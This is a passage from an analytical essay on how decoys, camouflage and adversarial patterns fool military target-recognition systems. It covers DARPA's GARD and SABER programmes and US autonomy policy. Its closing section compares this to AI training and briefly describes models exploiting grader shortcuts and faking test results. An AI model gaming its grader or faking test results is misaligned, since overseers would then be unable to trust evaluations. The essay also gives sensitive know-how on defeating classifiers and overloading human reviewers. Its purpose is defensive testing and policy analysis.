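| Plain decoy, both sensors | $10,000 | 9% | $111,000 |
| Heated decoy, both sensors | $12,000 | 30% | $40,000 |

The thermal sensor more than triples the enemy's cost when the decoys are plain, but a $2,000 heater cuts the increase to 20%. The heater is worth adding for the enemy as long as it costs less than 2.33 times the plain decoy, or about $23,300 here. Many Ukrainian inflatables already have heat sources, so a thermal camera may add less protection than its designers expect. A sensor that could detect the weight of several tonnes of missiles in the launcher would add more, because weight is hard to imitate in a decoy that troops have to carry and inflate.

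The sensors can also fail together for ordinary reasons, such as smoke or a steep viewing angle. The designer also has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor independently detects 90% of real launchers. If the system requires both to agree, it finds only 81% of the launchers. If either is enough, it finds 99%, but the plain decoy now succeeds 51% of the time.

### Stricter and looser rules

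This choice matters more when civilians are present. The table uses invented numbers for a system that makes three independent checks, say of shape, heat and movement. Each check accepts a launcher 80% of the time, a camouflaged launcher 50%, a decoy 30% and a civilian lorry 10%.

| Rule for attacking | Launcher | Camouflaged launcher | Decoy | Civilian lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks agree | 51% | 13% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
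| At least two agree | 90% | 50% | 22% | 2.8% |
| One is enough | 99% | 88% | 66% | 27% |

The strictest rule rejects almost all decoys, but it also misses seven out of eight camouflaged launchers. A commander who is losing soldiers to those launchers will want to relax it. But if the rule required two checks instead of three, then in an area with 2 plain launchers and 1,000 lorries, the system would select about 1.8 launchers and 28 lorries.

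Every setting of the rule involves this tradeoff. An enemy can use camouflage to push the commander towards a looser rule, or decoys to push the commander towards a stricter one, and civilians bear much of the risk when the rule is loose. Improving every column at once requires a measurement that separates the groups better.

### Ambulances and white flags

Designers can add exclusions, such as never attacking a vehicle marked with a red cross. But a red cross is also a proxy for "medical vehicle", just as an outline is a proxy for "launcher", and anyone can paint one on a vehicle.

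The mark stays useful mainly because of the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses of war, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender and then opening fire, or posing as a wounded soldier or a civilian in order to attack. The protocol separately prohibits misuse of the red cross, even if nobody is hurt. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a similar ban on perfidy.

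An inflatable launcher is legal, but a launcher disguised as an ambulance is not. The law depends on what the disguise imitates, because a fake ambulance puts real ambulances in more danger, whereas a fake launcher draws fire to itself. A classifier can't detect that difference, since in both cases an object shows features of a class it doesn't belong to.

An army would usually be wrong to remove the exclusion because an enemy abuses it. Suppose there are 50 real ambulances in an area and the enemy paints red crosses on 5 supply trucks. A weapon that ignored the mark would hit a real ambulance in 10 out of 11 attacks on marked vehicles. The army would do better to let the 5 trucks through or have people investigate them individually.

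Computed patterns raise a harder legal problem because they might make a recognition model label a tank as an ambulance while any person looking at it still saw a tank. The protocol's drafters in the 1970s were thinking of human trust, and it is unclear whether fooling only a machine counts as inviting an adversary's confidence.

### Training on known decoys

Engineers can collect examples of enemy decoys and train the system to reject them. This should work well against decoys the enemy keeps using, but it may do little against new ones, as the AIM-9P's trouble with Soviet flares shows.

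A fairer test is to leave a whole type of decoy out of training. With ten known types, engineers can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat for each type. If the system rejects 99% of familiar decoys but only 40% of types it hasn't seen, 40% is the better forecast for the next new decoy. Even that may be too optimistic, since the enemy will choose a type that works.

Training a system to reject decoys can also make it miss real targets. If a dummy contains parts of real equipment, the system may learn to treat those parts as signs of a decoy. Once the system reliably ignores a particular dummy, the enemy can disguise a working launcher as that dummy.

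A decoy may help the enemy even if the system rejects it. Maurin hypothesizes that it would use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before being rejected.

### Checking the background before acceptance

Buyers could include the background-only and target-only controls from the radar experiments in an acceptance test. Shaya recommends reporting both controls, and the gap between training and test angles, alongside any accuracy figure. The problem also appears outside large pretrained networks. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 80.6% on full MSTAR images and 61.8% when a 96-pixel square hid the vehicle.

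An acceptance test needs a pass threshold as well as a measurement. A buyer could place the same vehicles on new ground and limit how far accuracy may fall. This would make more sense than requiring background-only accuracy to be close to guessing, which few real collections would pass because armies keep certain vehicles in certain kinds of place.

These controls require few resources, and an enemy cannot directly counter them because they take place before deployment. But they miss any shortcut that is part of the vehicle. A network that recognises Russian trucks by their green paint would pass a background test perfectly and might then fail on a striped truck. Engineers could find that shortcut only if they thought to vary the paint as well.

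### Declining to decide

A system can refuse to label anything too unlike its training examples and pass it to a person or leave it alone. That would be sensible for a striped truck or a somersaulting Marine. Building such a system is harder than it sounds, because a network's score doesn't necessarily fall on unfamiliar inputs. When Shaya's network first saw a vehicle at an angle, it usually gave it the name of another vehicle it had already seen at an angle.

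Refusing to attack strange objects also gives the enemy an easy defence, because a crew only has to make its truck look strange. If the weapon refers strange objects to a person instead, the enemy can try to overload that person. Suppose a system sees 1,000 ordinary objects an hour and refers 5% of them, and each takes 30 seconds to check. The 50 referrals take 25 minutes. If the enemy then scatters 100 odd-looking objects and the system refers 80 of them every hour, the reviewer has 65 minutes of work arriving each hour. Real targets then wait in a growing queue, even if the reviewer identifies every strange object correctly.

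### What a human reviewer adds

Adding a person doesn't make a system safe from decoys. The wooden HIMARS copies fooled human drone crews, even though people know things that a classifier may not and can ask why a valuable weapon is standing in an open field.

The two-sensor arithmetic also applies to human review. A reviewer who sees the same blurred video as the software will tend to be fooled by the same decoys, so the joint error rate stays high. A view from another angle, or a radio intercept, may help more than a second person looking at the first view. Review also needs time and a working data link. If an army gives its weapons autonomy because the enemy jams their links, it can't count on a person to check every target.

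### Provoking a reaction

All these remedies depend on observing an object. An army can also do something to the object and see what happens. Maurin's false radio call at Kotlyne worked this way. A drone might fly close to a suspected launcher to see whether soldiers run for cover or a radar comes on.

Suppose an area has 2 launchers and 6 decoys, so each object has a 25% chance of being real. Suppose also that real crews react 60% of the time, and something near a decoy reacts 5% of the time. A reaction multiplies the odds that the object is real by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, which raises the chance to 80%. Without a reaction, the chance falls to 12%.

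The enemy can train its crews to sit still. If they react only 10% of the time, a reaction raises the chance that the target is real to just 40%, and silence leaves it almost unchanged at 24%. The enemy can also make decoys that react. Maurin's company develops "firmwares and state machines that replicate tactical signatures". A state machine is a program that switches between set behaviours when triggered. The enemy also learns from a provocation that someone is watching, and a launcher may have time to leave.

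The method is dangerous around civilians if people take running as proof that a vehicle is military. A lorry driver may well run from a low-flying drone, so running shows only that someone is there and frightened.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded two programmes on deceiving military AI. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ran from about 2020 to 2024, mostly produced tools for researchers. These included Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. The photographs are useful because a pattern that works digitally can fail when printed, as the drone tests of printed patterns showed.

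The successor is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and have access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, according to Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*.

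Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are among the contractors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the programme will assess autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The red team can use more than patterns and decoys. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer a model runs on also counts as an attack. Language models are outside the programme's scope, although DARPA thought some experience of attacking them could transfer.

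DARPA's public descriptions of SABER cover its aims and methods, but not its findings. They don't include figures for how often a realistic attack defeats a system the American military plans to use. DARPA may have good reasons to keep such figures secret, but without them we can't tell from either programme how vulnerable these systems are.

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the directive's requirement that systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a system can't complete an attack in line with its commander's intentions, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Senior officials must approve covered systems before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence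 can waive this review for an urgent military need.

A good average over ten kinds of decoy means little against an adaptive enemy if one kind fools the system 90% of the time, because an enemy who discovers that kind will use only that one. Testing should therefore let the opposing team see the results, change its decoys and try again.

It also needs people who are good at deception. The Modern War Institute article points out that American Patriot batteries have no standard equipment for building or using decoys, and that the Army's manual on air defence techniques has only one sentence about decoys. This suggests that the skill is scarce, although the evidence concerns how American units protect themselves, not how testers work.

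The directive also requires new testing after a change to the system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning. This is a reasonable precaution, since retraining on a new decoy can introduce new errors, but it slows the response. If retraining takes a week and retesting takes a month, an enemy who changes decoys every 30 days will have changed them again before each update is ready. Armies could shorten the delay by preparing a fixed set of automatic tests in advance and keeping field trials for larger changes.

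According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026 and set a 90-day deadline, which meant 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking performance against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could help engineers spot deceptions that worked. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, report that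 by mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate text was still the committee's.

The policy does not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile, when the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them may make the important decision. A decoy that fools such software could misdirect many weapons at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

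How closely projects follow existing guidance is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists automatic target recognition among the uses it examined. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But if an army doesn't monitor a system in use, it may miss deceptions and be unable to retrain the system on them.

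### Objectives for other AI systems

Background controls are the easiest to apply to other AI systems because they don't require an adversary. Developers who train an automated grader on human ratings can test how well it predicts those ratings from an answer's length and formatting alone. If it predicts them well, the grader has a shortcut that a model trained against it might exploit.

Correlated errors are a problem for graders too. Two graders trained on the same ratings may both prefer long answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. Running a program on new inputs is a more independent check than asking a second grader to read the code. Like checking whether a launcher can fire, it tests something closer to what the designer wants, though a model with access to the tests might still fake the result.

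Adaptive testing is, if anything, more important in training. An enemy army tries a few decoys a month, while a training run may try millions of answers and reinforces whatever scores well. One large, repeatable grading error can therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour, even if the grader is right on average.

Researchers did something similar to provoking a response in the experiment where they told copies of a model different things about what its grader wanted, then compared how the copies behaved.

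The arguments about cost don't apply well to model training. An army has to buy each decoy, so a sensor that triples the cost per success can make decoys unattractive. A model that has found an answer that fools the grader can usually repeat it with no extra effort. If that answer earns full marks 90% of the time and honest work earns them 20% of the time, training will favour the false answer, even if it was very hard to find. Making it harder to find helps only if training never finds it. Otherwise, the developers have to fix the grader so that the false answer stops scoring well.

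The law on perfidy doesn't carry over to trained models either. When soldiers obey it, they do so because they fear punishment or want the enemy to respect their own ambulances, and training gives a model no comparable reason not to misuse a protected signal.

Developers have some advantages over an army. They can read a record of what the model did, rerun the model under changed conditions and alter its training, whereas an army usually sees only the decoys the other side chose to put out.
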